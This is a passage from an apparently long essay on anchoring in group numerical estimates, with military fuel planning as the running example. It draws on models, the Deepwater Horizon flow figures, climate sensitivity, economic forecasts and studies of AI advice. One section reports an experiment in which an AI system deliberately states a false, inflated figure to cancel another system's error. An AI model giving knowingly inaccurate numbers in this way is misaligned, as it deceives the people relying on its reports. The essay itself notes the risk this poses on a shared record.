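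The first speaker moves everyone else halfway before anybody has replied. Half of the second speaker's number then comes from the first, and when the others move towards it they are partly moving towards the first speaker again. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that in a group of equals the first speaker always ends up with the most influence and that it declines with each later position. In their model it halves each time, so for n members

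influence of the speaker in position i = 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

In a group of five, the first speaker has 16/31 of the influence, or about 52 per cent, and the last has 1/31, or about 3 per cent. Suppose four officers each worked out 100,000 gallons and the fifth copied the tool's estimate of 60,000. If the fifth speaks first, the group will settle on about 79,400. If the fifth speaks last, it will settle on about 98,700. A simple average would be 92,000.

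Speaking order makes no difference to an error that everyone already shares. If all five people arrive with an estimate of 80,000 because they have all seen the tool's figure, they will agree on 80,000 whatever order they speak in.

Opening a briefing with the tool's slide in effect makes the tool the first speaker, but its number, unlike a colleague's, never changes in response to the discussion. If the officers all start at 100,000 and move halfway to the slide's figure of 60,000, they will be at 80,000 after the first round. If the slide stays up and they treat it as another speaker in each later round, they will move to 70,000 and then 65,000, even though they have learned nothing new and are only counting the same number again.

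A careful officer could avoid some of this by noticing that the second speaker had just moved towards the first and giving the second number less weight, since it partly repeats the first. The members in the model don't make that correction. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's simulations of unequal groups, the first speaker kept some advantage even when all the others were more reliable, though the advantage shrank when the others were better at judging reliability. The researchers searched the literature for evidence of the effect in real groups and found none that was established, only anecdotes and some hints from studies of company boards. The 52 per cent therefore follows from the model's assumptions, and no one has measured the equivalent in a meeting.

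A second simulation, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, compared the effects of speaking first and being influential. The simulated groups ranked three options, a task closer to choosing between courses of action than to estimating fuel. Influence mattered more in groups of three, where the most influential member's original ranking was closest to the group's final one, or tied for closest, in 63.6 per cent of runs, against 54 per cent for the first speaker. In groups of seven, the most influential member's figure fell by about half, to 32.2 per cent, and speaking first became the bigger advantage. When the most influential member also spoke first, the combined advantage was larger than the two separate effects would suggest. In groups of 23 or more, the final ranking always matched that member's own.

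The result for large groups probably understates the effect of rank. The researchers drew each member's influence at random between 0 and 1, so in a group of 31 the most influential member would lead the next by only about 0.03 on average. A commander has a much larger lead over the staff. The finding about combining the most influence with speaking first may be more relevant to a headquarters, because a commander who opens a meeting by repeating the tool's figure has both advantages.

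### Revising a draft in turn

Staffs also settle numbers without bringing everyone together. A draft circulates, and a few people at a time amend it. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, analyse a simple version of this process, in which two randomly chosen members revise the current draft, two more revise the result, and so on. Each pair first moves from its own preferred numbers towards the draft, by a fraction λ that measures the strength of anchoring, and then bargains. If the two can't agree on a change, the draft stands. With a standard model of bargaining, this comes to

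new draft = λ × current draft + (1 − λ) × median of the current draft and the two preferred numbers

Suppose the draft uses the tool's estimate of 60,000 gallons, and two officers prefer 90,000 and 110,000. The median of the three numbers is 90,000, which becomes the new draft if there is no anchoring. With λ at 0.5, the new draft is 75,000. If one officer had preferred 50,000, the median would have been 60,000 and the draft would not have changed. A first number can therefore stay unchanged even without anchoring, because people who want to move it in opposite directions block each other.

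Anchoring makes the influence of a draft's starting value fade more slowly. Suppose two staffs have the same officers revising in the same order, but one starts from 60,000 gallons and the other from 140,000. Tu and Goel show that each revision shrinks the expected gap between their drafts to at most (1 + λ) ÷ 2 of its previous size. Without anchoring, the gap at least halves each time. With anchoring, it never shrinks to less than λ of its previous size. If λ is 0.8, at least 51 per cent of the gap remains after three revisions, which leaves the two drafts at least 40,960 gallons apart.

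Anchoring can be an advantage in the long run. Tu and Goel judge a draft by its average distance from all the members' preferred numbers. Without anchoring, the draft keeps jumping to suit the pair who handled it last, but when each pair is anchored and moves it only a little, it comes to reflect the views of many pairs. If preferences are spread evenly across the range, the average distance ends up 14 per cent above the lowest possible without anchoring, and less than 2 per cent above it with λ at 0.8. Tu and Goel prove that stronger anchoring never makes this long-run result worse, whatever the members prefer, but it doesn't always help. In a group where about 71 per cent want one extreme and 29 per cent the other, the average distance is 21 per cent above the minimum at any strength of anchoring.

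A staff may have to issue its order before the draft settles into its long-run pattern. Without anchoring, the draft's probable values take at most seven revisions to get within 1 per cent of the full range of their long-run pattern from any starting point, but with λ at 0.8 they take between 18 and 44. A fuel estimate that goes through three drafts before the order is issued would have most of the disadvantage and little of the benefit.

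The model also measures quality by closeness to what people want, which is reasonable for a shared rule or a budget but not for fuel consumption. A draft that every officer agrees on can still be 20,000 gallons short. In the model, the members' preferred numbers never change, however often they see the draft. If seeing 60,000 had already lowered what the officers thought the brigade needed, many careful revisions would bring the draft closer to their lowered estimates.

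### Errors on a shared record

The models assume that members hear each other's numbers correctly. In a headquarters, someone can mishear a figure or mistype it into a display. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, tested whether it matters where such an error enters. They had 600 online participants, in groups of four, estimate the temperature of a room in each of 25 rounds. Everyone could see a thermometer that was always right, though the instructions warned that it might not be. The temperature could be anything from 50 to 250 on a scale with no units, so some readings seemed implausible for a room. From the second round on, participants also saw the other three members' estimates from the previous round.

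Some groups saw each other's estimates exactly as entered. For other groups, the software altered the estimates by up to 5 degrees in either direction. In some of these groups, it altered each estimate separately for every reader, so readers could see different numbers. In the rest, it altered each estimate before storing it, so all readers saw the same wrong number.

The researchers counted a group as being in wrong consensus when its estimates were, on average, within 5 degrees of the group's mean, but that mean was at least 5 degrees from the true temperature. Groups with shared errors spent 21.7 per cent of rounds in this state, compared with 10.0 per cent for groups with separate errors (p = 0.016). About half the groups of each kind fell into wrong consensus at least once, typically starting in the third or fourth round, but those with shared errors stayed in it longer.

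People did not trust the shared record more. In both conditions they moved about half of the way towards the others' displayed estimates, allowing for the thermometer reading. What differed was how far the errors cancelled out. In a group of four, each person reads three estimates, which makes 12 readings. If every reading has its own error, 12 independent errors go into the group's next set of estimates. If the error enters before display, there are only four, and each affects three people. For a group of N, where v is the variance of one error,

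variance of the group's average error, separate errors = v ÷ (N × (N − 1))

variance of the group's average error, shared errors = v ÷ N

In theory, the second variance is N − 1 times the first, or three times as large in a group of four. The measured variances were 0.84 and 2.23, close to the predicted 0.83 and 2.50. With shared errors, people also changed their estimates in the same direction more often, so a mistaken shift would have looked like growing agreement.

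A machine estimate on a common display is a more extreme case because everybody reads the same number. If 20 officers each misread a correct figure independently, averaging their readings would remove most of the error, but as with the five matching reports, it can't remove an error in the figure itself. Separate mistakes are also easier to notice. If one officer has written down 60,000 and another 66,000, one of them will probably ask why, but they have no such reason to check when their numbers match.

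The experiment does not establish that shared errors are worse than no errors. Groups that saw each other's estimates unaltered were in wrong consensus for 16.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 21.7 per cent for groups with shared errors, and that difference could easily be chance. Part of the gap between the two altered conditions may be because separate errors helped. Groups with separate errors were more likely than groups with none to leave a wrong consensus, perhaps because the conflicting numbers kept people revising.

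The alterations also did not cause most of the error. In the first round, before seeing anyone else's estimate, people already guessed 14 to 18 degrees too low on average, and groups that started with a larger common bias did worse throughout. Salahshour and colleagues found that this common starting bias predicted a person's later error better than the person's own starting bias did. A headquarters staff would be in an equivalent position if all its members had seen the machine estimate before exchanging figures.

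The participants could see each other's numbers but could not ask for the reasons behind them, whereas members of a staff can. In other respects, errors may have been easier to correct in the experiment than in a headquarters. The software drew new errors every round, so they tended to cancel over time, whereas a wrong consumption rate in a planning tool produces the same error every time an officer consults it. The participants could also see the right answer throughout, while a staff planning a future operation cannot.

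A single correction to a common display reaches everyone, which is an advantage over figures that officers have copied into their own files. But the correction changes only the displayed number, and estimates that officers have already derived from the old figure stay the same until someone recalculates them.

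## Whether later evidence displaces the first number

After the brigade has been moving for a day, its battalions report that they drew 100,000 gallons of fuel. The logistics section must then decide how far to revise the tool's estimate of 60,000. That depends on how reliable the two figures are, just as it does when officers combine the tool's estimate with their own. If the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 20,000 gallons and the daily reports' errors have one of 10,000, the reports should get a weight of 0.8, which raises the estimate to 92,000. A small revision can also be sound. A second day of reports at 100,000 raises the estimate only to about 95,600, because it is by then slightly more reliable than one day's reports.

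Sometimes new evidence should replace the old number completely. If the officers learn that the tool assumed road travel but the brigade is driving across country, they should give the 60,000 figure no weight, because it was calculated for a different kind of move. The direction of the next revision should also be hard to predict. If officers have raised a figure three times and expect to raise it again, they should raise it now.

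A sound revision also updates every figure calculated from the old number. At 92,000 gallons a day, the brigade needs 37 tanker loads instead of 24, and its stock will last about 3.3 days instead of five. An officer who says that the brigade burns 92,000 gallons but still briefs five days of supply has accepted the evidence but failed to recalculate how long the stock will last. One who says 65,000 gallons and 4.6 days has divided correctly but revised the first estimate too little. The next convoy may come too late in both cases, but only the second error might be due to anchoring.

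### The flow rate of the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. Oil from the Macondo well, which the rig had been drilling for BP, flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until July. Two 2010 draft staff papers from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling trace the official estimates of the flow and how they were used. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* covers the estimates, and *Stopping the Spill* covers the attempts to close the well.

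Officials revised their earliest statements about the leak. On 22 April the Coast Guard told reporters that the rig was leaking 8,000 barrels a day, and on 23 April Rear Admiral Mary Landry, who led the federal response, said that no oil was leaking from the well. Underwater vehicles then found two leaks in the riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig. The Coast Guard and BP announced a flow of up to 1,000 barrels a day, a number that apparently came from BP without supporting documentation.

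The next figure came from a scientist at NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, who emailed a one-page note to Landry's scientific adviser on 26 April. Nobody had asked for it. From watching the main leak, the scientist assumed an opening 40 centimetres across, a speed of 15 centimetres a second, and a mixture that was half oil:

flow of oil = area × speed × share of oil = 0.126 m² × 0.15 m/s × 0.5 ≈ 0.0094 m³/s

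That is about 5,100 barrels a day. The note gave the speed as between 7 and 30 centimetres a second, which implies 2,400 to 10,200 barrels a day, and it left out the second leak. The scientist called the estimate very rough and meant it as a warning that the flow was several times the official figure of 1,000. On 28 April Landry announced that the output "could be as much as 5,000 barrels". The announcement turned a mid-range figure for one leak into an upper limit for both, and 5,000 barrels remained the official estimate for a month.

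| Date in 2010 | Who made the estimate, and from what | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP, basis not given | Up to 1,000 |
| 27 April | Outside analyst, satellite images | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| 28 April | Government, from the NOAA note | Up to 5,000 |
| 1 May | Outside oceanographer, colour of the slick | 26,500 |
| 13 May | Three outside scientists, video of the main leak | 10,000 to 50,000 |
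| 27 May | Government's technical group | 12,000 to 25,000 |
| 10 June | Government's technical group | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 15 June | Technical group and the energy secretary's team | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| 2 August | Government, pressure readings and modelling | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

Much better evidence was available by the middle of May. BP released a thirty-second video of the main leak on 12 May, and within a day three scientists had used it to make estimates far above 5,000. One of them, Steven Wereley, used a computer program to track shapes in the plume from frame to frame. After BP released video of the second leak, he told Congress that the total was about 50,000. BP responded to the first estimates by saying that nobody could measure the flow accurately. It had earlier approached the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution about a project that would have included measuring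 the flow, but cancelled it to concentrate on a containment dome. Woods Hole took measurements on 31 May, which eventually gave an estimate of 59,200.

The government's technical group included Wereley, but its first range was far too low. According to the National Commission's staff, the range of 12,000 to 25,000 combined the lowest values that members of the group's video team thought possible. Some members had also calculated maximums, several above 50,000, but the group did not release them. Although its press release called the range a lower bound, readers could easily miss this beside two definite numbers. On 15 June the government announced a range of 35,000 to 60,000, taking the lower figure from the group and the upper from a new estimate by the energy secretary's team.

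From 24 April on, every change to the official figure was upward. By early June, a reader of the press releases could have guessed the direction of the next change. By the standard above, the official estimate was therefore moving too slowly.

The estimate of 60,000 may have had a shaky basis. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* credits it to a pressure sensor that BP had placed in the collection cap on 13 June. But *Stopping the Spill* describes a gauge in the same cap that barely responded when a lightning strike halted collection on 15 June and was probably malfunctioning. Better support came in July from sensors accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch, and from academic work using other methods. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) reports that a peer-reviewed assessment left the August figures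 unchanged.

### Which decisions relied on the low numbers

The people cleaning up the surface said they had never planned on the official figure of 5,000 barrels a day. By 23 April, the Coast Guard and NOAA had a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, and by early May BP was giving them a worst case of 60,000. The Commission's staff were still checking this account, but they could not conclude that the official figure had harmed the clean-up. The same response organisation therefore had an estimate that was about right as well as the official figure, which was too low by a factor of twelve, and used them for different purposes.

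The low estimates had more influence on the work at the seabed. In early May BP lowered a 98-ton dome over the main leak to funnel oil up to a ship. It said publicly that the dome would remove about 85 per cent of the oil. The ship could process 15,000 barrels a day, which was more than enough for a flow of 5,000 barrels but only a quarter of a flow of 60,000. Ice-like crystals of gas and water clogged the dome before it was in place, and government officials thought the unexpectedly large flow was part of the reason. But a better estimate might not have changed the decision to try the dome. BP executives said no other ship was available, the alternatives weren't ready, and the dome was unlikely to make the leak worse.

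BP next tried to stop the flow with a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well fast enough to force the oil back down. Engineers at the US national laboratories entered a flow of 5,000 barrels a day into their model, which indicated that BP would have to pump more than 20 barrels of mud a minute. BP planned to pump at about twice that rate, and its own modelling suggested that the top kill would probably fail if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. On the day it began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was 13,000. The official replied that a new government estimate was about to come out, with a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000. The engineer said there might be some margin, and the operation went ahead. BP pumped at up to 80 barrels a minute over three days but failed to stop the flow.

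The low figure may also have affected how people explained the failure. BP told the government that the mud had probably escaped through broken pressure-relief disks in the well's casing. If so, closing the well at the top could force oil out through the surrounding rock. BP and the government therefore shelved the idea of capping the well and turned to collecting the oil. Several government scientists later thought it more likely that the oil had simply been flowing too fast for the mud to stop it.

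The failed operation was evidence about the flow. BP's chief executive had publicly put the chance of success at 60 to 70 per cent. Suppose, in line with that estimate, that the top kill had a 35 per cent chance of failing at a low flow, and that it was certain to fail at a high one. Someone who had thought the two flows equally likely should then have thought a high flow nearly three times as likely as a low one. A high flow would still not have proved that the disks were intact. The government's scientists considered BP's theory plausible, and caution about capping the well might have been right at any flow rate. BP closed the well with a new cap on 15 July.

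BP made a similar mistake in early June, when it expected equipment that could handle 15,000 barrels a day, and then 25,000, to capture the "vast majority" of the oil. The second figure was the top of the government's range at the time, which was made up of minimum estimates. Doug Suttles, a senior BP executive, later said he was surprised that 25,000 had not been enough. BP said it added capacity as fast as it could find suitable ships, but a Coast Guard official told the National Commission's staff that BP had not considered chartering ships from other companies until the government pressed it.

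### Why 5,000 lasted

Anchoring could have kept the figure in place, but some of the people involved also had reasons to prefer it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter* reports that BP admitted in its 2012 guilty plea that a senior executive had manipulated internal estimates to understate the flow. BP also admitted withholding data that contradicted the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day while its engineers were producing much higher numbers. The SEC (2012), the US financial regulator, alleged that BP had internal data indicating a possible flow of up to 146,000 barrels a day. A jury later acquitted the executive of making false statements to investigators. According to CBS News' *Ex-BP exec David Rainey not guilty of lying in oil spill*, prosecutors had accused him of making his calculations match the government's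 estimate, while the defence said he had made them honestly.

It is also hard to tell anchoring from motive in a headquarters. If an operations section keeps using 60,000 gallons after the battalions report 100,000, its officers may be anchored, they may want to avoid the delay to the attack that the higher figure would cause, or they may never have seen the reports. The oil spill resembles staff work more than most laboratory studies do, because it involved a chain of command, a deadline and specialists in separate offices. One government engineer worked at BP's headquarters for over two months without dealing with the national laboratories' team, which sat fifteen floors above.

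### The range for climate sensitivity

Estimates of climate sensitivity changed much less than the oil figures, over a much longer period. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) put it near 3 °C "with a probable error of 1.5°C", as quoted in The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right*. Assessments were still using the resulting range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C more than thirty years later.

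The range drew on physical intuition and only two early climate models, according to Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*. The modeller Syukuro Manabe recalled in *Science* in 2004 that his model had given 2 °C and James Hansen's 4 °C, and that Charney subtracted half a degree from the first and added half a degree to the second. The group also considered whether processes that the models left out would raise or lower the result, then kept the central estimate and allowed for a large uncertainty.

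In *Anchoring devices in science for policy* (1998), van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range for climate sensitivity an anchor, meaning something closer to a stable point of reference than to the arbitrary starting number in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. *Boundary Objects* (Lahn, 2022) explains their argument. Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models. When they had to report to governments, it became a summary of how much warming to expect, and policymakers came to treat it as a measurable property of the climate. Each group could use the number in its own way without agreeing on exactly what it meant. Bert Bolin, a member of Charney's group, later chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and in 1995 he presented the same range to the first conference of governments under the UN climate treaty.

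Changing a number that many people use is disruptive, whether or not they are psychologically anchored to it. If five battalions have planned their movements around a fuel allocation, raising it by 2 per cent may cause more trouble than it prevents. Leaving it alone is then reasonable, provided that somebody still knows the better figure and notices when the difference becomes too large to ignore.

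Van der Sluijs and colleagues also found that scientists kept the range while changing what it meant. Charney's group, for example, called it a "probable error". In statistics, that term normally means that the true value has an even chance of lying inside the range, which for a bell-shaped distribution implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 °C. The IPCC later called the same range "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66 per cent, which implies a standard deviation of no more than about 1.6 °C. If Charney's group used its term in the strict sense, the uncertainty had fallen by more than a quarter while the ends of the range stayed the same.

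This suggests that the range may instead have lasted because the evidence remained consistent with it. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist quoted by Carbon Brief, thinks the 1979 group greatly underestimated its uncertainty, so later progress mostly justified a range that had been too narrow. For example, if the evidence in 1979 justified a margin of 3 °C either way but the group stated 1.5 °C, adding new evidence with a margin of about 1.7 °C would reduce the justified margin to 1.5 °C. The published range would stay the same, although scientists would have halved their real uncertainty.

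The range did move in both directions when the evidence changed. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013. It also gave no best estimate in 2013, an omission that Pearce (2013) discussed. A World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) workshop report attributes the lower bound's return partly to new studies of the historical temperature record, which the IPCC had too little time to reconcile with the more complex models. People who were stuck on the 1979 range would not have left it in 2007, though the old number may have made it easier to go back.

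In 2020 Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from physical processes, the historical record and the distant past in an explicit calculation. The resulting 66 per cent range was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C when they varied their assumptions (Rice, 2025, *Climate Sensitivity*). In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C. Its best estimate was 3 °C (*AR6 WGI Headline Statements*), the same as Charney's. An unchanged number is therefore weak evidence of anchoring. A stronger test would be to give the current evidence to people who had never seen the old range. That is hardly possible with climate scientists but would be easy with officers from another brigade.

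### Consensus forecasts of economic figures

Economic forecasts make it possible to test for anchoring over many revisions. Before each monthly release of figures such as retail sales, surveys collect analysts' predictions and publish a consensus. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, tested whether the consensus stayed too close to the values of previous months. If forecasters give those values an excess weight of w, their errors follow a pattern:

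expected error (actual − forecast) = w ÷ (1 − w) × (forecast − recent value)

If the recent value is 100, the forecast is 106 and w, the weight on the recent value, is 0.25, the actual figure should average 108. Campbell and Sharpe found this pattern across a broad set of releases, and in some the predictable errors were sizeable. They noted that either anchoring or forecasters' professional incentives could produce it. Bond yields responded only to the part of each surprise that could not be predicted from the pattern, which suggests that traders allowed for the bias.

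Hess and Orbe (2013) replied in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?* that the bias was a statistical artefact. The test compares a forecast with past releases but leaves out the other information analysts use, and Hess and Orbe argue that this information produces the apparent anchoring. Correcting the forecasts for the supposed bias did not improve them. This is a serious objection, because removing a real and stable bias should help. But it is hard to reconcile with the bond market result, since traders would have had little reason to make a correction that didn't work.

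A consensus can also look anchored when every forecaster is behaving sensibly. Suppose the tool estimates 60,000 gallons, and five sections each have independent evidence that points to 100,000 and is as reliable as the tool. Each section rightly weights the two figures equally and reports 80,000, so the average is also 80,000. But the five pieces of evidence together are five times as reliable as the tool, so someone who had all of them would give the tool only one-sixth of the weight and estimate about 93,300. In this case, unlike the one Hess and Orbe describe, moving the average away from the common starting point would improve it. A chief of staff could do better still by collecting the sections' evidence instead of their conclusions.

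### Corrections that arrive after a group has agreed

New evidence often reaches a staff after its meeting has ended. Minson and Mueller (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, compared people who made numerical estimates alone with pairs who made them together. When both then saw other people's estimates, the pairs gave them less weight. The pairs' greater confidence in their own numbers statistically accounted for this difference, but they were no better than individuals at judging whether their own estimate or the outside one was more accurate.

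Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013) replied that groups have a good reason for giving outside information less weight. A pair's combined estimate is usually more accurate than one person's, so a pair has less to gain from a third estimate. If all three estimates are equally reliable, an individual should give the outside one a weight of one half, and a pair should give it only one third. Minson and Mueller disagreed in their own reply. In the original study, they had calculated that the pairs' final estimates would have been more accurate if the pairs had used outside estimates as much as individuals did.

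Both sides can be partly right. People generally give other people's estimates too little weight. Suppose individuals give an outside estimate a weight of 0.3 when the best weight is 0.5, and pairs give it 0.2 when the best weight is 0.33. The pairs are right to use it less than individuals do, but they would still gain by raising their weight to 0.3.

The defence of groups is weaker when the members have all started from the same machine estimate. The three officers each settled halfway between the tool's 60,000 gallons and their own evidence, and their average was 80,000. A battalion that has driven the ground now reports 100,000, and its reports have a standard deviation of 20,000. If the officers treat their three estimates as independent and each as good as the battalion's, they will give the report a quarter of the weight and move to 85,000. But their average has a typical error of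 about 20,800 gallons, because all three estimates share the tool's error. If errors of that size are usual and equally likely in either direction, the officers should give the report slightly more than half the weight and move to about 90,400.

Minson and Mueller's pairs revised their estimates in a laboratory, where no plan depended on the numbers. A staff that has agreed on 80,000 may already have briefed it, requested tankers and sent orders to the battalions, so accepting the battalion's report means extra work as well as admitting a mistake. But the report is a record of fuel drawn, which officers should find harder to dismiss than a stranger's guess.

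## What changes when AI gives the estimate or does the staff work

In most of the experiments so far, the first number came from a wheel, a lawyer or another participant. An AI system's estimate might have a stronger effect than these because officers expect a computer to calculate correctly, or a weaker one because they distrust it. Language models can also now write running estimates and briefing slides, so a wrong fuel figure could pass through several planning steps before any officer reads it.

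### Pathologists with an AI estimate

Before some genetic tests, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because the test can miss a mutation if there are too few. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made this estimate for 20 images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI system's estimate beside each one. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

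The experts gave the AI's number an average weight of 0.51. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. If an officer's own evidence pointed to 100,000 gallons and the tool estimated 60,000, that 0.06 difference in weight would lower the final estimate by 2,400 gallons, or about one tanker load. Experts with more experience gave the AI less weight, and those who felt more confident while using it gave it more.

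The experts were more accurate with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But their decisions did not improve in the same way. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, and in 67 of the 560 assessments an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Estimates can become more accurate on average while more decisions go wrong, because a small shift near the threshold can change the decision, while a large improvement far from it does not. With 300,000 gallons in stock and a convoy due in four days, the fuel estimate has a similar threshold at 75,000 gallons a day.

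The countdown made these reversals worse but not more common. When experts abandoned a correct answer, their estimates were off by an average of 19 points without time pressure and 28 with it.

The weight of 0.51 may be too high, because nobody looked at the images a second time without the AI. Suppose an expert first said 40 per cent, then saw the AI's 50 and said 45. The researchers' measure counts this as a weight of 0.5, but the expert might have said 45 on a second look anyway. The measure also ignores direction, so an expert who moved away from the AI, from 40 to 35, would still score 0.25. A statistical model of the same data gave the AI's number a weight of 0.44, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second look both depend on what is in the tissue, so they would tend to agree even if the expert ignored the AI.

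A weight of about a half could also be sensible. The AI was very accurate on roughly half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so ideally the experts would have followed it closely on some and ignored it on others. They followed it less when it was inaccurate, but it still influenced them.

Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Comparing that figure with the weight people give AI advice cannot show whether AI has a special authority, because the advice and the tasks differ. A better test is to give people identical advice and change only whether it is labeled as coming from a human or an AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experimental paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, cites a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues that did this. The experiment's data suggest that people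 may respond in the same way to both labels. If so, telling officers that a figure came from a machine would do little to change how far they follow it.

### Advice from several AI systems

A staff may have more than one AI tool. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people made a numerical forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. When the advice was numbers from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. An officer who did the same, with an initial estimate of 100,000 gallons and a figure of 60,000 from each of two tools, would end up at about 73,000. That weighting would be best if the three figures were equally reliable and their errors independent. But if both tools relied on the same consumption table, a mistake in the table would get two-thirds of the weight.

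The experiment also tested a way to cancel out bad advice. If one system's number is too low, the other can deliberately give one that is too high. For example, if the true figure were 100,000 and one system reported 60,000, the other would report 140,000, and someone who averaged the two would be right. This lowered the average error but did not remove it, partly because the method was designed for people who would give no weight to their own forecasts. The method would be dangerous on a shared record, where a supply planner might see only the 140,000.

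In some rounds, people had to take an extra step to see one AI system's numbers, and not everyone tried. Officers looking at a common display can't choose whether to see such numbers.

Agreement between AI systems has a strong effect of its own. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, before and after seeing the predictions of one, three or five AI systems. Each system was right 70 per cent of the time. On two of the three tasks, people who saw three systems were more accurate than people who saw one, though the difference on the income task was small (73.7 against 70.6 per cent). Seeing five systems brought no further improvement.

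The table shows what people did in the three-system condition when their first answer differed from the majority of the AI systems.

| Task | Gave up a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Gave up a right answer when two of three were wrong | Accepted a correction when all three AIs were right | Accepted a correction when two of three were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
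| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting system roughly halved the chance that people would give up a right answer, but it also made them less willing to accept a correction when they were wrong. Systems that agree are usually more likely to be right, so following a unanimous panel is often reasonable. But Tsuchiya and Baba had trained all the systems for each task on the same 500 cases, so their agreement, like that of the five matching staff reports, was weaker evidence than it seemed.

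### Groups with the same AI advice

The people in the earlier experiments worked alone. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 three-person groups that received the same kind of AI advice. The task was to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Everyone practised first, with feedback on how often the AI was right. They then saw each defendant's profile with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used. The groups discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

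Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but the two did not differ significantly in accuracy. In the chat logs, members used the AI's prediction as a reference point for their first opinions and sometimes to settle disagreements, which may explain why groups followed it more. This gives some support to the idea that an officer who cites a tool's figure could prevail over colleagues who doubt it.

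Discussion may not have caused all of the difference. If 70 per cent of individuals agreed with the AI on a case, a majority vote among three of them would agree with it 78 per cent of the time, even without discussion. COMPAS was right about only 57 per cent of the defendants in the main task, so following it more closely could hardly have made the groups much more accurate, though following a better tool more closely might have helped them.

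Groups whose members approached the cases in different ways relied less on the AI but were no more accurate. A staff could become more sceptical of its AI tools without making better decisions. Encouragingly, groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong AI prediction.

In *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024), 256 people worked in pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes, then saw an AI recommendation and chose again. The advice improved their choices in every version of the task, especially when they had to consider eight factors instead of four. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju attribute the gain to pairs combining the advice with their own judgment, because the pairs that improved did not simply agree with the AI more.

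Some pairs got exact figures for things like traffic, while others got ranges or probabilities. Those with ranges were less accurate, disagreed with the AI more and talked for longer after seeing its advice. Showing a commander the full range of a fuel estimate could therefore lengthen the meeting, though that may be worthwhile if the range reflects real uncertainty. The study didn't test people working alone, so it can't show what working in pairs added. The contrast with Chiang and colleagues also doesn't prove that deciding first protects a group, since the tasks and the AI systems were different too.

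The groups in both studies chose between options, while the pathologists and forecasters gave numbers but worked alone. A staff discussing a fuel estimate works on a number as a group, and none of these experiments measured whether discussion reduces the influence of an AI system's number.

### A staff made of AI agents

In all these experiments, a person read the AI's output before passing it on. That was not so in an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley describe in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students carried out mission analysis in the usual way. Two others built a set of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to follow written instructions for a task, and had the agents do the same work.

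| Agent | What it read | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | The whole scenario, Army doctrine and the commander's guidance | Running estimates, shortfalls, facts and assumptions, tasks, risks |
| Intelligence | The base order, its intelligence annex and doctrine | Analysis of the terrain and the enemy, a plan for collecting intelligence |
| Combined | The products of the first two agents | Timeline, problem statement, mission statement, criteria for comparing courses of action |
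| Briefing | The products of the other agents | Slides |

The two students finished in two hours, including an hour to set up the agents, while the fourteen students took about five hours. Weist and Kepley judged the AI briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. They thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'.

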